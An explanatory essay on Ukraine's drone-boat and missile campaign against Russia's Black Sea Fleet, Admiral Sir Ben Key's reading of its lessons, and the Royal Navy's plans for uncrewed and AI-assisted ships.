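# Admiral Sir Ben Key on lessons from Ukraine's maritime drone war in the Black Sea

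## How Ukraine fought Russia's Black Sea Fleet

Ben Key, then Admiral Sir Ben Key, was First Sea Lord, the professional head of the Royal Navy, from November 2021 to May 2025. The Ministry of Defence terminated his commission in July 2025 after a conduct investigation. While he was in office, Ukraine drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the Ukrainian coast with almost no warships of its own. Key's view of that campaign mattered because he was responsible for a fleet that, like Russia's, relied on a fairly small number of large crewed ships.

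Naval strategists distinguish sea control from sea denial. A navy has sea control when it can use an area of sea for as long as it needs to, for instance to land troops or escort merchant ships. Sea denial is the more modest aim of stopping an enemy from using the area, and a country can achieve it without being able to sail there itself. In February 2022 Russia had close to full control of the Black Sea outside Turkish waters. Ukraine could not take control itself, but it could try to make the water too dangerous for Russian ships.

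### The campaign, 2022 to 2024

Russia began the full-scale war with roughly 49 warships and seven submarines in the Black Sea, according to *Ukraine Defeated Putin's Black Sea Fleet* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026). It used them to cut off Ukraine's ports, threaten a landing at Odesa and fire cruise missiles inland. Ukraine scuttled its only frigate, the *Hetman Sahaidachny*, at its berth in Mykolaiv as Russian troops approached, and on 3 March 2022 Russian aircraft sank the patrol ship *Sloviansk*. Within days, the Ukrainian fleet had almost ceased to exist, the naval analyst H I Sutton writes in *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine's Success in the Black Sea*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI.

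The fleet's first reversal came from land-based missiles. In April 2022 two Ukrainian-made Neptune anti-ship missiles hit the port side of the Russian flagship, the cruiser *Moskva*, and it sank. Accounts differ slightly on the cause. Engelsberg Ideas' *Learning the right lessons from Ukraine’s naval war*, an essay by Joshua Huminski, credits "uncrewed systems and surveillance drones", while RUSI and Defense One's *Navies face ‘dreadnought moment' as Ukraine destroys more Russian warships* (2023) name the Neptune. Drones may have helped to find or watch the ship, but missiles did the damage, so Russia's most famous loss of the war was not a drone boat's victory over a cruiser. Ukraine then sank the supply ship *Spasatel Vasily Bekh* with Western-supplied Harpoon anti-ship missiles. Together, the Neptunes and Harpoons pushed Russian ships back from the western side of the north-western Black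 Sea, but the fleet was still safe beyond their range.

Ukraine reached further with uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), boats that a remote operator, software or both can steer. In October 2022, several USVs broke through the defences of Sevastopol, the fleet's main base in Crimea, and travelled deep into the harbour, where they targeted the ship that had replaced the *Moskva* as flagship. The raid sank no major warship, but it showed that small boats could get into a defended harbour.

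Ukraine's drone boats began to do serious harm in the summer of 2023. Sea Baby boats damaged the Kerch bridge, which joins Crimea to Russia. Defense One dates the attack to 17 June, but other accounts give 17 July, which is very probably right. In August a drone boat travelled hundreds of miles and struck the landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak* at Novorossiysk, on Russia's coast. The ship survived only because the Russians towed it back to port in time. The attack involved no missiles and took place in waters that Russia had good reason to think secure.

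On 13 September 2023, Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with missiles and drone boats together, damaging the submarine *Rostov-on-Don*, which was in dry dock, and the landing ship *Minsk*. Grant Shapps, then Britain's defence secretary, later said in a speech included in the proceedings of the Council on Geostrategy's *First Sea Lord’s Sea Power Conference 2024* (2024) that a Storm Shadow, an air-launched cruise missile donated by Britain, had hit the submarine. A drone boat could hardly have reached it in dry dock. A missile probably hit the *Minsk* too, though the early reports do not specify which weapon damaged which vessel. Key spoke at a London arms fair hours after the attack, which gave his remarks there much of their force.

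Cruise missiles also hit the fleet's headquarters in Sevastopol. Forces News' *Ukraine war shows Royal Navy how to strike unprepared enemy* reported that in February 2024 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that uncrewed surface drones had destroyed the landing ship *Caesar Kunikov*, and released film of the attack. RUSI also lists a missile corvette, a patrol ship, a minesweeper and several landing craft among the vessels that USVs sank or destroyed after the *Olenegorsky Gornyak*. In general, missiles hit ships in Crimean ports and off the Ukrainian coast, while drone boats hit ships that were under way or too far east for the missiles to reach.

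According to Huminski, Ukraine had pushed the fleet out of Sevastopol by October 2023. Russia moved nearly all its major ships to Novorossiysk, cut back its patrols and stopped sending supplies for Syria through the Black Sea. The fleet's staff seem to have stayed longer than the ships. In June 2026 the underground group Atesh claimed that officers were preparing to move the fleet's command bodies to Novorossiysk, according to the Ukrainian agency УНН's *рф готовит эвакуацию органов управления Черноморского флота из оккупированного Севастополя* (2026). A later Ракурс item relaying Sky News, *Украина уже уничтожила около трети Черноморского флота РФ, пишет Sky News*, reports that the command centre has already moved.

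With Russia's warships gone from the western Black Sea, Ukraine reopened its sea lanes for grain. This arguably mattered more than any single sinking, and it went beyond denying Russia the use of those waters, since Ukraine was now using them itself. But Ukraine's control was fragile. Engelsberg Ideas cautioned that the fleet could become far more relevant if Moscow ordered it to attack grain ships, which Moscow had not done at that point.

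### How a drone boat works and what it costs

The typical Ukrainian USV is a few metres long, with a camera, a satellite terminal and an explosive charge in the bow. Most could be built in a garage or a small industrial unit, and designers keep the price down by using commercial parts. An operator ashore watches the camera feed over the satellite link and steers the boat into its target. Sutton calls high-capacity two-way satellite links, such as Starlink and Kymeta, the main technical enabler, and doubts that the boats would have been nearly as effective a few years earlier.

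A person steered Ukraine's drone boats over a data link, so they were remotely controlled rather than autonomous. An autonomous boat's software chooses its own actions within set limits. Ukraine was exploring automation for the last mile of an attack, where jamming may cut the link, but it did not have to wait for that to work. Human pilots adapted to what they saw, and Ukraine could field piloted boats faster than it could have developed fully automatic ones.

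Without a crew, a boat can make a one-way trip, so it needs half the fuel or can go twice as far on the same amount. It needs no bunks or galley, so it can be small enough to be hard for a ship's radar to detect, and it makes a poor target for an anti-ship missile. It also barely needs a harbour, so there is no predictable berth to bomb. Its main weakness is attack from the air. Ukraine has put air-defence missiles on some boats, which has reduced the problem but not solved it.

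Huminski uses a price of $250,000 a boat. RUSI estimates that around ten boats are lost for each kill, or about $2.5 million per ship at that price, which is very little for a warship. Output is harder to establish. Ivan Sybryiakov of SpetsTechnoExport, a Ukrainian arms exporter, told Defense One in September 2023 that the Magura V5, one of the main types, could be built at a rate of 20 a week. He was selling the boat, and his figure was for capacity rather than actual output. Public information gathered for Sutton's commentary, written some time after August 2023, pointed to a little over 100 USVs of all types, or about five weeks' production at Sybryiakov's rate.

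According to the same commentary, the traditional navy did not run the offensive missions that became public. Military intelligence (the GUR) used the Magura boats, and the security service (the SBU) used the Sea Babies. Both agencies depended on Starlink, which they did not own. Press reports in 2023 said that Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, had earlier limited its use, which interfered with a planned drone-boat attack on Russian ships. An enemy can also jam the system. Sybryiakov still called Starlink a "very big advantage".

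### Conditions that favoured Ukraine

Geography helped Ukraine, because Sevastopol is roughly 300 kilometres across the water from Odesa and Novorossiysk about twice as far, so a small boat with enough fuel for a one-way trip could reach either. Western governments gave Ukraine intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) to help it find and track targets, though how much this contributed to particular strikes is mostly not public. They also gave it Harpoon, Storm Shadow and, later, American ATACMS ballistic missiles, none of which it could have built in time. ATACMS put ships in Crimean ports at further risk.

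Turkey's control of the straits may have mattered as much as any weapon. Under the Montreux Convention of 1936, Turkey governs passage between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea and can bar the warships of countries at war. It did so in 2022, with an exception for ships returning to their home base. Russia therefore could not replace a lost frigate or large landing ship from its Northern or Pacific fleets for as long as the war lasted. The closure also worked against Ukraine, because no Western navy could have sent it a submarine by sea. But Ukraine had much less to lose, because the weapons it was using came by road or from its own workshops.

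Russian mistakes helped Ukraine. According to Huminski, most of the attacks caught ships at anchor or in port. Alessio Patalano, a professor who spoke to Forces News, faulted the Russian navy for failing to protect its ships in Crimea.

### How much of the fleet Ukraine has hit

In May 2024 Shapps told the Sea Power Conference that "almost 30%" of the Black Sea Fleet was damaged or destroyed. In April 2026 General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, Key's successor, said in *First Sea Lord Speech at RUSI* that Ukraine had used maritime drones, uncrewed vessels and long-range strikes to "destroy or disable" a third of it. Shapps's figure could include a ship with light damage that returned to sea a month later, whereas Jenkins's covers only ships that were destroyed or could not do their job. Neither man said how many ships he counted in the fleet, or whether they included small craft. The difference of three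 or four percentage points therefore does not show how much of the fleet Ukraine hit in the two years between the speeches.

Independent writers have estimated the fleet's losses. Axe (2026), in *The Battered Russian Black Sea Fleet Can Still Launch Dozens of Cruise*, counts 20 of 60 large ships sunk or damaged. Smart and Pfarrer estimate that Ukraine has destroyed or severely damaged 30% of 56 vessels, or about 17. The estimates are similar despite their different counting methods, so about a third sunk or damaged is a fair summary. Neither includes the intact ships that stay in harbour, which account for much of the effect of sea denial.

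### The campaign in 2026

In July 2026 the Ukrainian navy's spokesman, Dmytro Pletenchuk, said that Russia had lost its dominance in the western, central and part of the southern Black Sea and could no longer blockade Ukraine, according to 24 Канал's *Ситуация кардинально изменилась* (2026). He also said that Russian ships had almost stopped going to sea, even to launch Kalibr cruise missiles. On 14 July the navy confirmed that a newer drone boat, the Sargan-3000, had sunk the *Izumrud*, a patrol ship of Russia's FSB security service, near Novorossiysk, killing and wounding crew members, as УНН's *ВМС підтвердили знищення корабля фсб рф "Ізумруд" під новоросійськом* (2026) reported. On 12 August Ukrainian missiles and drones struck Novorossiysk. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that they had hit air defences and piers at what he called the fleet's last major stronghold in the Black Sea,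 while Russia's defence ministry said it had shot down more than 500 drones, according to ABC News' *An overnight Ukrainian blitz damages Russia's Black Sea naval stronghold, Zelenskyy says* (2026). The same month Diena.lt's *Rusijos Juodosios jūros laivynas po Ukrainos smūgių priverstas slapstytis* (2026) reported that the fleet had withdrawn its warships from operations at sea after Ukraine damaged two of its main frigates.

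Pletenchuk's claim about the Kalibrs did not hold for long. A Russian corvette fired eight of them on 19 August, and on 20 November up to three warships fired 22 as part of a barrage that hit power plants and bridges. Axe estimates that seven or eight ships and submarines able to launch the missile survive. Kalibrs can hit Ukraine from close to the Russian coast, so the fleet can still do a good deal of harm even though it has lost the use of most of the sea.

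The war at sea has spread to merchant ships. *Ukraine Anti-Ship Drones Set Russian Shadow Fleet Tankers Afire At Furious Pace* (Korshak, 2026) reported that Ukrainian drones were setting fire to tankers of Russia's shadow fleet, the ageing vessels it uses to export oil despite sanctions, faster than either side hit tankers in the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s. Two weeks later, *Black Sea Naval War Hots Up as Russia, Ukraine Trade Fiery Attacks* (Korshak, 2026) reported that both countries were attacking each other's civilian shipping, which they had mostly left alone before. This is close to the danger Huminski had described. In September, Ukrainian sea drones struck the port of Sochi for the first time, according to *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi* (Altman, 2026).

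Russia has also adapted, by keeping its ships behind layers of floating booms and jamming Ukrainian drones. Jenkins said in April that the Ukrainians had to upgrade their drones every day to keep ahead of the jamming, though he was speaking of drones in general, not only boats. Russia now also sends out its own uncrewed boats, which Ukraine has had to hunt. *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud* (Zoria, 2026) reports the Ukrainian navy's statement in November that a Sargan 3000 had beaten a second Russian drone boat in a night action, and includes the navy's film of the encounter.

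The largest change of 2026 is the distance at which Ukraine attacks. On 22 November Ukrainian drone boats attacked the corvette *Merkury* in the Libyan port of Benghazi, about 1,000 miles from Ukraine. The corvette sank with only its bow above water, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian sea drones sink Russian warship in Libya, killing Russians and Libyans* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reported Zelensky's statement that Ukraine had used seven boats. In Magdy's *Suspected Ukrainian sea drones hit Russian warship at Benghazi naval base* (2026), Libyan officials said the defenders had destroyed at least four and two had got through.

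How the boats got there is in dispute. The same officials said that they came from a base run by Ukrainian forces in western Libya. The SBU says that a "mothership" carried them to the launch area, according to *Beyond the Black Sea*, an article from the Ukrainian state-linked outlet UNITED24 Media. Either way, Ukraine had to transport the boats most of the distance, so the raid is better evidence of its ability to move and launch them abroad than of their range. *Beyond the Black Sea* counts five Russian military-linked vessels hit in 12 days, from the Gulf of Finland to Libya. Ukraine has also kept attacking nearer home. On the night of 2 December, drones of a type not yet reported struck two commercial ships at anchor near the Russian port of Azov, according to Militarnyi's *Drones Strike Two Vessels at Russia’s Port of Azov* (2026).

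## What Key concluded from the Black Sea

Key talked about the Black Sea a few sentences at a time, in speeches and interviews that were mostly about shipbuilding, trade or China. His remarks show that he already held most of his views on uncrewed ships when Russia invaded. He drew from the war a vivid example and a warning about Britain's own ships, but his general position changed little.

### Before the invasion

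On 10 February 2022 Key spoke to industry leaders at Rosyth, the Scottish yard that was building the navy's Type 31 frigates. HMS *Dreadnought* had been launched 116 years earlier to the day. Her steam turbines and ten heavy guns made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Admiral Jacky Fisher, First Sea Lord at the time, had pushed the design through. In *Admiral Sir Ben Key's speech to industry leaders in Rosyth* (2022), Key credited the ship with moving the navy from sail to steam. British battleships had in fact given up sails a generation earlier, but his argument did not depend on this. He said that only historians would know whether the navy was living through another such turning point, and that in the meantime it should behave as if it were, because "the threat is setting the pace". He meant the new ships that Russia and China were building and the cheap technology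 that armed groups could now buy.

Six days later Key gave an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS dates the event to 16 February 2022, eight days before the invasion. The interviewer, Seth Jones, pointed out that Russia had 40 combat ships in the Black Sea and asked how to face a resurgent Russian navy. In the transcript, *The Future of the Royal Navy*, Key replied that Russia had studied Western strengths and weaknesses and built up its own relative advantages, and that Western navies needed to do the same analysis. Neither man suggested that Ukraine might drive those ships away.

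When Jones asked about autonomy, Key again cited *Dreadnought* as proof that the navy had always embraced new technology. He then named two jobs for uncrewed craft, searching a minefield and keeping a long watch ahead of a fleet, neither of which involves attacking a ship. He called autonomy "merely part of the fabric of what we require", because war is in the end a contest between people. If two countries sent uncrewed ships to fight each other, he argued, the same number of people would still be elsewhere with their quarrel unresolved.

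### The first months of the war

On 5 May 2022, three weeks after the *Moskva* sank, Key asked an audience in London whether the war in Ukraine had overturned the Integrated Review, the government's 2021 statement of foreign and defence policy. In *First Sea Lord's speech at Sea Power Conference* (2022), he answered that it had strengthened some of the review's conclusions, though he admitted that some British assumptions about Russia had been wrong. The fighting that impressed him was on land, where lightly equipped Ukrainian troops were beating tanks. He thought this confirmed the navy's existing plan for the Royal Marines to fight in small, fast groups.

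Key recalled HMS *Sheffield*, the destroyer that Argentina hit with an air-launched missile in the Falklands War almost exactly 40 years before, as a reminder that "big items, and lives can be lost". He did not name the *Moskva*, but his listeners can hardly have missed the parallel. He added that the loss had not stopped the navy in 1982, so he was treating the sinking of a large warship as a loss to be expected in war between states rather than a sign that large warships were obsolete. He also said that the navy needed to be "autonomous", modular and agile, but did not connect this to Ukraine.

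*First Sea Lord's speech to the Council on Geostrategy* (2022), which Key gave on 19 July, does not mention drones. Ukraine's first big drone-boat raid on Sevastopol was still three months away, so the omission is little evidence of Key's judgement. The first lesson he drew was economic. Russia's blockade of Ukraine's ports had helped to push up food and fuel prices in countries far from the fighting. His larger worry was China, and he warned that "focussing solely on the Russian bear risks missing the tiger". He said that China would be learning from the war too, and that Western governments that had overestimated Russia's forces should be careful not to underestimate China's. He also said that recent events had not changed the Royal Navy's direction.

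### The "Dreadnought moment"

Key used his best-known phrase in the *Sea Power Conference keynote speech* of 17 May 2023, before the speech that made it famous. He said that the challenge ahead felt generational, "like another Dreadnought moment". He was referring to the speed of technological change, which he thought might soon leave the hull as one of the few parts of a ship to stay the same throughout its life. He did not mention the Black Sea or Ukraine's drone boats. In the same speech he defended expensive ships against critics who wanted more hulls for the money, arguing that Russia's newest submarines were among the quietest in the world and that finding them took costly equipment.

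On 13 September 2023, hours after the strike on Sevastopol, Key spoke at DSEI, a large arms fair in London. According to Defense One, he said that uncrewed vessels and automation had brought a "dreadnought moment" and that navies were facing "something completely new, a paradigm shift". His examples of progress were British and included *Cetus*, an uncrewed submarine then in development. In Defense One's paraphrase, he said navies should consider weapons and tactics similar to those Ukraine had used in its attacks. He also said they should rethink their defences, and that Britain must "make sure we don't make ourselves vulnerable to the very same things".

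Key's remarks were more cautious than the headlines. Breaking Defense's *Ukraine's attack on Sevastapol 'strikes into the heart' of maritime 'advantage'* (2023) quotes him at greater length, and there he limited the claim to operational advantage "in the Black Sea at the moment". He said that the Ukrainians were "redefining or demonstrating what can be done", and demonstrating is a much weaker claim than redefining. The attack was also an odd basis for claiming a revolution in uncrewed ships. Russian officials counted at least ten cruise missiles and claimed to have shot down seven, so the attack was at least as good evidence for the value of missiles against ships in dock.

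In his keynote at the fair, Key described the navy as being in a race. "We are not setting the pace; our adversaries are doing that," he said, according to Armada International's *UK First Sea Lord stresses need for navy to accelerate technological and operational change* (2023). He had made the same argument at Rosyth 19 months earlier, in nearly the same words. Armada's account of the keynote does not mention Ukraine.

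### Mines, grain and the Turkish straits

Key's RUSI lecture, *The Utility of Maritime Power in Global Security* (2023), probably also dates from September, because he called Shapps his new boss and described the September 2022 attack on the Nord Stream pipelines as a year old. He left out drone boats there too. He used the term "sea denial" for what Russia was doing to Ukraine's trade. Mines had stopped free movement across large parts of the Black Sea. The Black Sea Grain Initiative, brokered by Turkey and the United Nations, moved almost 33 million tonnes of cargo in 12 months, but Key said exports fell almost to nothing after Russia refused to renew it. Britain was teaching Ukraine's navy to clear mines, and was also giving training and advice that, by his account, helped Ukraine take the fight to the Russian navy.

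The lecture commemorated the Gallipoli landings of 1915, which the Allies attempted after mines and shore guns had stopped their fleet from forcing the Dardanelles. Key compared those defences to what strategists now call anti-access and area denial, and concluded that a navy needs landing forces and a wide range of other capabilities to win control of the sea. His example fits poorly with the phrase "something completely new", because a weaker defender was using cheap weapons to keep a strong fleet out of narrow waters more than a century ago. Ukraine added the ability to carry the threat hundreds of miles into the enemy's harbours.

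At the same event Key explained why NATO ships were staying out of the Black Sea, presumably in answer to a question, because the remark is not in the published text. He said that if Turkey let NATO warships through the straits, it would have to let Russian ones through too, and that Turkey wanted to keep the Black Sea Fleet "isolated from broader resupply". He was describing Turkish policy more than the letter of the treaty, because Britain was not at war and the Montreux Convention's bar did not cover its ships. He thought Turkey had good reasons for this policy. Nobody was asking Britain to clear mines there, and he would not rule anything in or out, which is much weaker than the Mirror headline that RUSI reproduced, *Royal Navy ships may be sent to Black Sea to clear mines*. Key therefore knew that Ukraine was fighting a fleet that could not get reinforcements, but he did not go on to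 discount the campaign's lessons for that reason.

### The Washington interview of October 2023

Key gave his fullest answer about the war's naval lessons on 17 October 2023, in a second interview with Jones. He separated tactical lessons from strategic ones (CSIS transcript, *UK's First Sea Lord on the Royal Navy*, 2023).

For Key, the tactical lesson was innovation. He said the Ukrainians were "thinking differently about how you achieve sea control, sea denial", and insisted that these classic terms still had "huge relevance". Ukraine was pushing the Russians back by asymmetric means, without trying to match them ship for ship. He asked what this meant for Britain, both for its own attacks and for its defence against enemies who copied the method, but left the question open. Although Jones had asked about strikes on naval targets around Crimea, Key named no weapon in his reply. His position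 is more conservative than "paradigm shift" suggests, since in his view navies still seek control and denial, and Ukraine has found a new way to achieve them.

Key's strategic lesson was about blockade, which he said could have a "strangulation effect" on a country's economy and hurt people far from the fighting. He presented this as an old truth that the war had confirmed, citing the Atlantic convoys of both world wars. NATO needed to be sure that it had the means to keep trade moving. The two lessons have somewhat different implications. Drone boats and missiles can keep an enemy fleet away from a coast, but a country that depends on imports also needs sea control to get merchant ships safely across an ocean.

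Jones then asked where the Russian navy was heading. Key said he saw no sign of significant damage to its major capabilities, and that the war had not affected its nuclear submarines, long-range aviation or strategic nuclear forces. He thought Russia was unlikely to try seizing NATO territory for some years, because its army was battered and its border with NATO had grown longer since Finland joined. He expected deniable attacks instead, and mentioned GUGI, the Russian underwater research organisation, in connection with seabed pipelines. He said it would be "negligently complacent" to think the risk had gone.

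Key was right about the submarines, which belong to the Northern and Pacific fleets, well away from the fighting, but he overstated his claim about the aircraft. A Ukrainian drone had destroyed a Tu-22M3 bomber at the Soltsy air base in August 2023, and in June 2025, just after he left office, Ukraine hit many more bombers on the ground. His statement in the RUSI lecture that Russia's naval and air assets were "less affected" than its army is more accurate.

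The last question was about AI and uncrewed systems. Key said the navy was "relentlessly curious" about them but cautioned against expecting "a robot war" any time soon. He said uncrewed systems could multiply a force's effects and keep watch over long distances, while people would still decide whether to act. "This is complementary stuff," he said. "This isn't replacement." He had told Jones much the same in February 2022, and his view had not changed after 20 months of war.

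Part of Key's reasoning was that people settle a conflict in their minds, and that this usually requires some of them to be in physical danger, because "otherwise the jeopardy just isn't there". The Black Sea campaign only partly supports this. Ukraine's drone-boat operators sat ashore, far from their targets, and Russia still moved its fleet. But the ships the boats hit had Russian sailors aboard, so one side did face the danger Key described. The campaign is evidence that a country can win at sea while exposing few of its own people, but we can't infer from it what would happen if neither side had crews at risk.

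### Key's remarks in May 2024

Ukraine had sunk several more ships by the Sea Power Conference of May 2024. Key still predicted, in his foreword to the Council on Geostrategy's proceedings, that Russia would probably come out of the war with its navy and nuclear forces "broadly intact". Heavy losses in the Black Sea do not contradict this, since the Black Sea Fleet is only one of Russia's four main fleets. Anne-Marie Trevelyan, then minister for the Indo-Pacific, told the conference that the rest of the Black Sea Fleet was in hiding and added, possibly addressing Key, "as you said, probably only for now".

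In the foreword, Key compared the Royal Navy's transformation to the change from sail to steam, or from coal to oil, but he did not connect it with Ukraine's drones. He came closer in an on-stage conversation with the broadcaster Dan Snow. George Allison, who was in the audience for the UK Defence Journal, wrote that Key stressed the importance of uncrewed and autonomous ships and pointed to Ukraine's innovative use of them. Allison did not quote Key on this point, so Key's exact claim is unclear.

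In his own speech to the conference, Shapps was much more open than Key about how the Black Sea had changed naval war. He said that events in the Black and Red Seas showed "a new military age" had begun, and that Britain had to avoid being put on the defensive as Russia had been. His response included buying equipment faster and reserving at least 5% of the defence budget for research and development.

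### The argument as a whole

Key never laid out his reasoning in order, but his remarks fit together roughly as follows.

1. Adversaries are improving their forces quickly, and a navy that stands still will lose its advantage. Key said this before the invasion, and it does not rest on Ukraine.
2. A country with almost no warships can push back a much larger fleet if it finds new tactics and weapons. This rests entirely on Ukraine.
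3. An enemy could use the same methods against British ships. Key inferred this from Ukraine.
4. A blockade can strangle an economy, and Britain depends on trade by sea. The war supplied a fresh example of something he already believed.
5. Russia's submarines and nuclear forces are still dangerous. This is a judgement about what the war in Ukraine did not reach.
6. People decide wars, and machines extend what people can do. Key said this before the invasion too.

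Key concluded that the Royal Navy should move quickly to learn methods like Ukraine's and to defend against them, and should add uncrewed vessels while keeping its crewed ships and submarines.

Key had already called for rapid change at Rosyth, so that call does not depend on Ukraine. The Black Sea campaign adds a specific warning about the danger to large ships. It is poor evidence that adversaries set the pace, because Ukraine, Britain's friend, set the pace there and Russia failed to keep up. It does support the claim that the side that adapts faster can beat the side with more ships, which is still a reason for Britain to hurry.

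The inference from Russian ships to British ones is the weakest step in Key's argument. He offered it as a warning, which requires only that such an attack could happen. Deciding what Britain should buy would also require knowing how likely an attack was to succeed against ships that were better defended, at sea and far from the enemy's coast. Key did not address this in any of these speeches.

The *Dreadnought* comparison remained in use after Key left office. In April 2026 Jenkins gave RUSI's first Lord Fisher lecture and praised Fisher as one of the country's greatest innovators. But the comparison only partly fits Key's own view. *Dreadnought* was a bigger, more powerful crewed warship that made older ones obsolete. If drone boats did the same, they would make obsolete the frigates and destroyers that Key was working to build, and he said outright in Washington that uncrewed systems were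 not a replacement. He seems to have meant the comparison to convey the scale and speed of the change, since at various times he also likened it to the moves from sail to steam, coal to oil and analogue to digital.

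## AI and uncrewed ships in the Royal Navy's plans

### What Key wanted from AI

Key made his clearest statement about AI in his Sea Power Conference speech of May 2023, where he said the goal was "enhanced lethality and survivability through the deployment of AI-enabled capabilities". He found the pace of change in AI "breath-taking", and he wanted the navy to be "deliberately ambitious" because friends and possible enemies were all adopting AI. In practical terms, he wanted the navy to improve how it gathered, processed, moved and stored data, in its offices as well as in combat. This was a sensible place to start, because AI tools, such as those that detect submarines in sonar recordings, depend on stored data.

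In the Washington interview of October 2023, he added that uncrewed systems would help people "to understand very fast what's going on", but that those people would still decide whether to act. "For all the AI that's available", he said in the CSIS transcript, judgements like "do we or do we not" take place in the mind. He gave the example of Israel's war against Hamas, then ten days old. Israel had very advanced forces, but Hamas was hiding among civilians and holding hostages, and Key said technology alone would not solve that problem.

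This division of labour is easy to apply when a ship is tracking a submarine for hours. It is harder when a missile or a group of drone boats is seconds away, because a person may only have time to let the software fire. Key did not say on either occasion how much of a ship's defence he would automate, although defence is where AI might do most to help a ship survive.

Key is not known to have used Ukraine to argue for AI-enabled targeting. He did not mention Ukraine in the May 2023 speech. In Washington, Jones asked about Ukraine and AI in separate questions, and Key did not connect his answers. He came closest at the London arms fair in September 2023, when he spoke about uncrewed vessels and automation hours after the strike on Sevastopol. But automation is much broader than AI, and his published remarks from that day do not mention AI-enabled targeting.

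### AI in Ukraine's drone boats

Key did not cite Ukraine's campaign as evidence for AI, and it would have been weak evidence because people steered the boats. The attacks are good evidence that a boat with no crew aboard can sink a warship, but they don't show that software would have found, recognised and hit the ship as well as a human pilot did.

AI would help most when an enemy jams the link between an uncrewed ship and its operators. Software can hold a course towards a fixed point fairly easily, as ordinary autopilots do, though it needs another way to find its position if the enemy jams satellite navigation too. Recognising a particular ship through a wet camera at night is much harder, and a mistake could kill the crew of a merchant vessel.

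Ukraine has been moving in this direction. In October 2025 the SBU, the security service that runs the Sea Baby boats, showed reporters a new version and said it had AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting. The agency was describing its own weapon, and "assisted" suggests an operator was still in charge. The new version appeared after the attacks Key had discussed, so it cannot explain their success.

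In RUSI's *Lessons for the Royal Navy’s Future Operations*, Sidharth Kaushal, a sea power specialist, makes a more specific case for using AI to defend against drone boats. Russia has used helicopters and aircraft against Ukraine's boats with some success. If the Royal Navy did the same, its Merlin and Wildcat helicopters would have to hunt drone boats as well as submarines, and the navy already has too few of them. Kaushal suggests that autonomous systems could do this instead. He thinks machine learning and computer vision may soon be good enough to engage small surface targets against a cluttered background, which he considers a simpler problem than finding submarines.

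Kaushal also points out that destroying uncrewed boats kills nobody, so a navy might accept more autonomy in targeting them than it would elsewhere. But this only holds if the software can tell a drone boat from a fishing boat. His suggestion fits Key's worry that an enemy could use Ukraine's methods against British ships, and it is a better argument for AI than anything in Ukraine's attacks.

### Uncrewed ships and aircraft under Key

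Most of the navy's uncrewed projects were still in trials when Key left in May 2025. In Washington, he had described the navy's approach as "fail-fast". Small teams looked for promising technology, and another group worked out how to bring the best of it into service at scale. The navy had made more progress in finding technology than in bringing it into service.

The trials ship *Patrick Blackett* joined the navy in 2022 and was in service for most of Key's time in office. In May 2023 it was being used to test a quantum accelerometer with Imperial College London. The instrument measures a ship's movements precisely enough to calculate its position without satellites, which would be useful for both crewed and uncrewed ships.

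*Cetus*, the uncrewed submarine that Key mentioned at the arms fair, was nearly ready for trials. The navy had ordered it in December 2022 and named it *Excalibur* on 15 May 2025, about the time Key left. It is 12 metres long, and the navy bought it for experiments rather than front-line patrols.

Uncrewed minehunting had got further. The navy was replacing crewed minehunters, such as HMS *Sandown*, which Key had once commanded, with boats and underwater vehicles controlled from a safe distance. In early 2025 it received the first complete system from a joint programme with France. But the equipment's mother ship, *Stirling Castle*, had spent much of the previous year in port because the Royal Fleet Auxiliary, the navy's civilian-crewed support service, could not find enough sailors to crew it.

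Progress with carrier aircraft was slower. Key said in May 2023 that uncrewed helicopters and jet-powered Banshee drones would be the first step towards a mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft on carriers and escorts. He also wanted long-range surveillance and attack drones that could take off from and land on a carrier. The Mojave, a large American drone, did both in a trial on HMS *Prince of Wales* in November 2023. But when the carrier left for the Pacific in April 2025, its drones were small ones for moving stores between ships. Banshees had not joined its regular air wing.

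In his long-term plans, Key assumed that both carriers would have an "entirely uncrewed" air wing, according to Wall in *Royal Navy Chief Sees Future Carrier Air Wings As Uncrewed*. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in Washington that uncrewed systems were not a replacement, because such an air wing would replace every pilot aboard. He may have had different periods in mind, since he also told Jones that nobody could forecast many decades ahead.

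Key also expected smaller crews on the planned replacements for the *Albion*-class ships, which carry marines and landing craft and need about 400 people each. A crew of about 100 has been linked to the new ships, but Allison writes that Key was very clear he had no specific number in mind. The ships were still at the design stage when he left, and the government has since dropped the programme.

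A shortage of sailors, which had nothing to do with Ukraine, was a large part of the reason for smaller crews. In the May 2023 speech, Key said that competition for workers was fierce and that many recruits no longer wanted a career for life. Allison adds that automation would keep sailors out of danger. This was already the main argument for uncrewed minehunting, although Kaushal thinks missiles and drones have strengthened it by making minefields more dangerous to work near. Rivalry with China also mattered, and Key defended the work on *Patrick Blackett* by citing estimates that China made half of the world's public investment in quantum technology in 2021.

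### Jenkins's Hybrid Navy

General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the Royal Marine who succeeded Key, has made uncrewed vessels central to his plans. His first speech in the job, *First Sea Lord General Sir Gwyn Jenkins Speech at DSEI 2025* (2025), set out the rule "uncrewed wherever possible; crewed only where necessary." Key had wanted to add uncrewed vessels to a crewed fleet, whereas under Jenkins's rule the navy has to justify putting people aboard.

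Jenkins's main example was a Type 26 frigate, a crewed anti-submarine ship, sailing into the North Atlantic with two uncrewed escorts that use AI to work with it. The escorts would protect the frigate and carry extra sensors, weapons and decoys. He argued that uncrewed ships would be simpler, so Britain could build more of them and adapt them more easily to different jobs.

The government turned this into a list of ships in the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which came out on 30 June, according to Scott (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*. It includes four kinds of uncrewed vessel:

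- Type 91, which carries missiles.
- Type 92, which detects submarines.
- Type 93, an extra-large uncrewed submarine.
- Type 94, which carries radar.

A new crewed warship, the Common Combat Vessel, would connect and control the uncrewed ships in a task group. In an air attack, for instance, a Type 94 might detect an incoming missile and a Type 91 might fire at it, both under the command of people aboard the Common Combat Vessel. The Ministry of Defence wants to start introducing this system in the early 2030s and to build at least six of the crewed ships by 2035.

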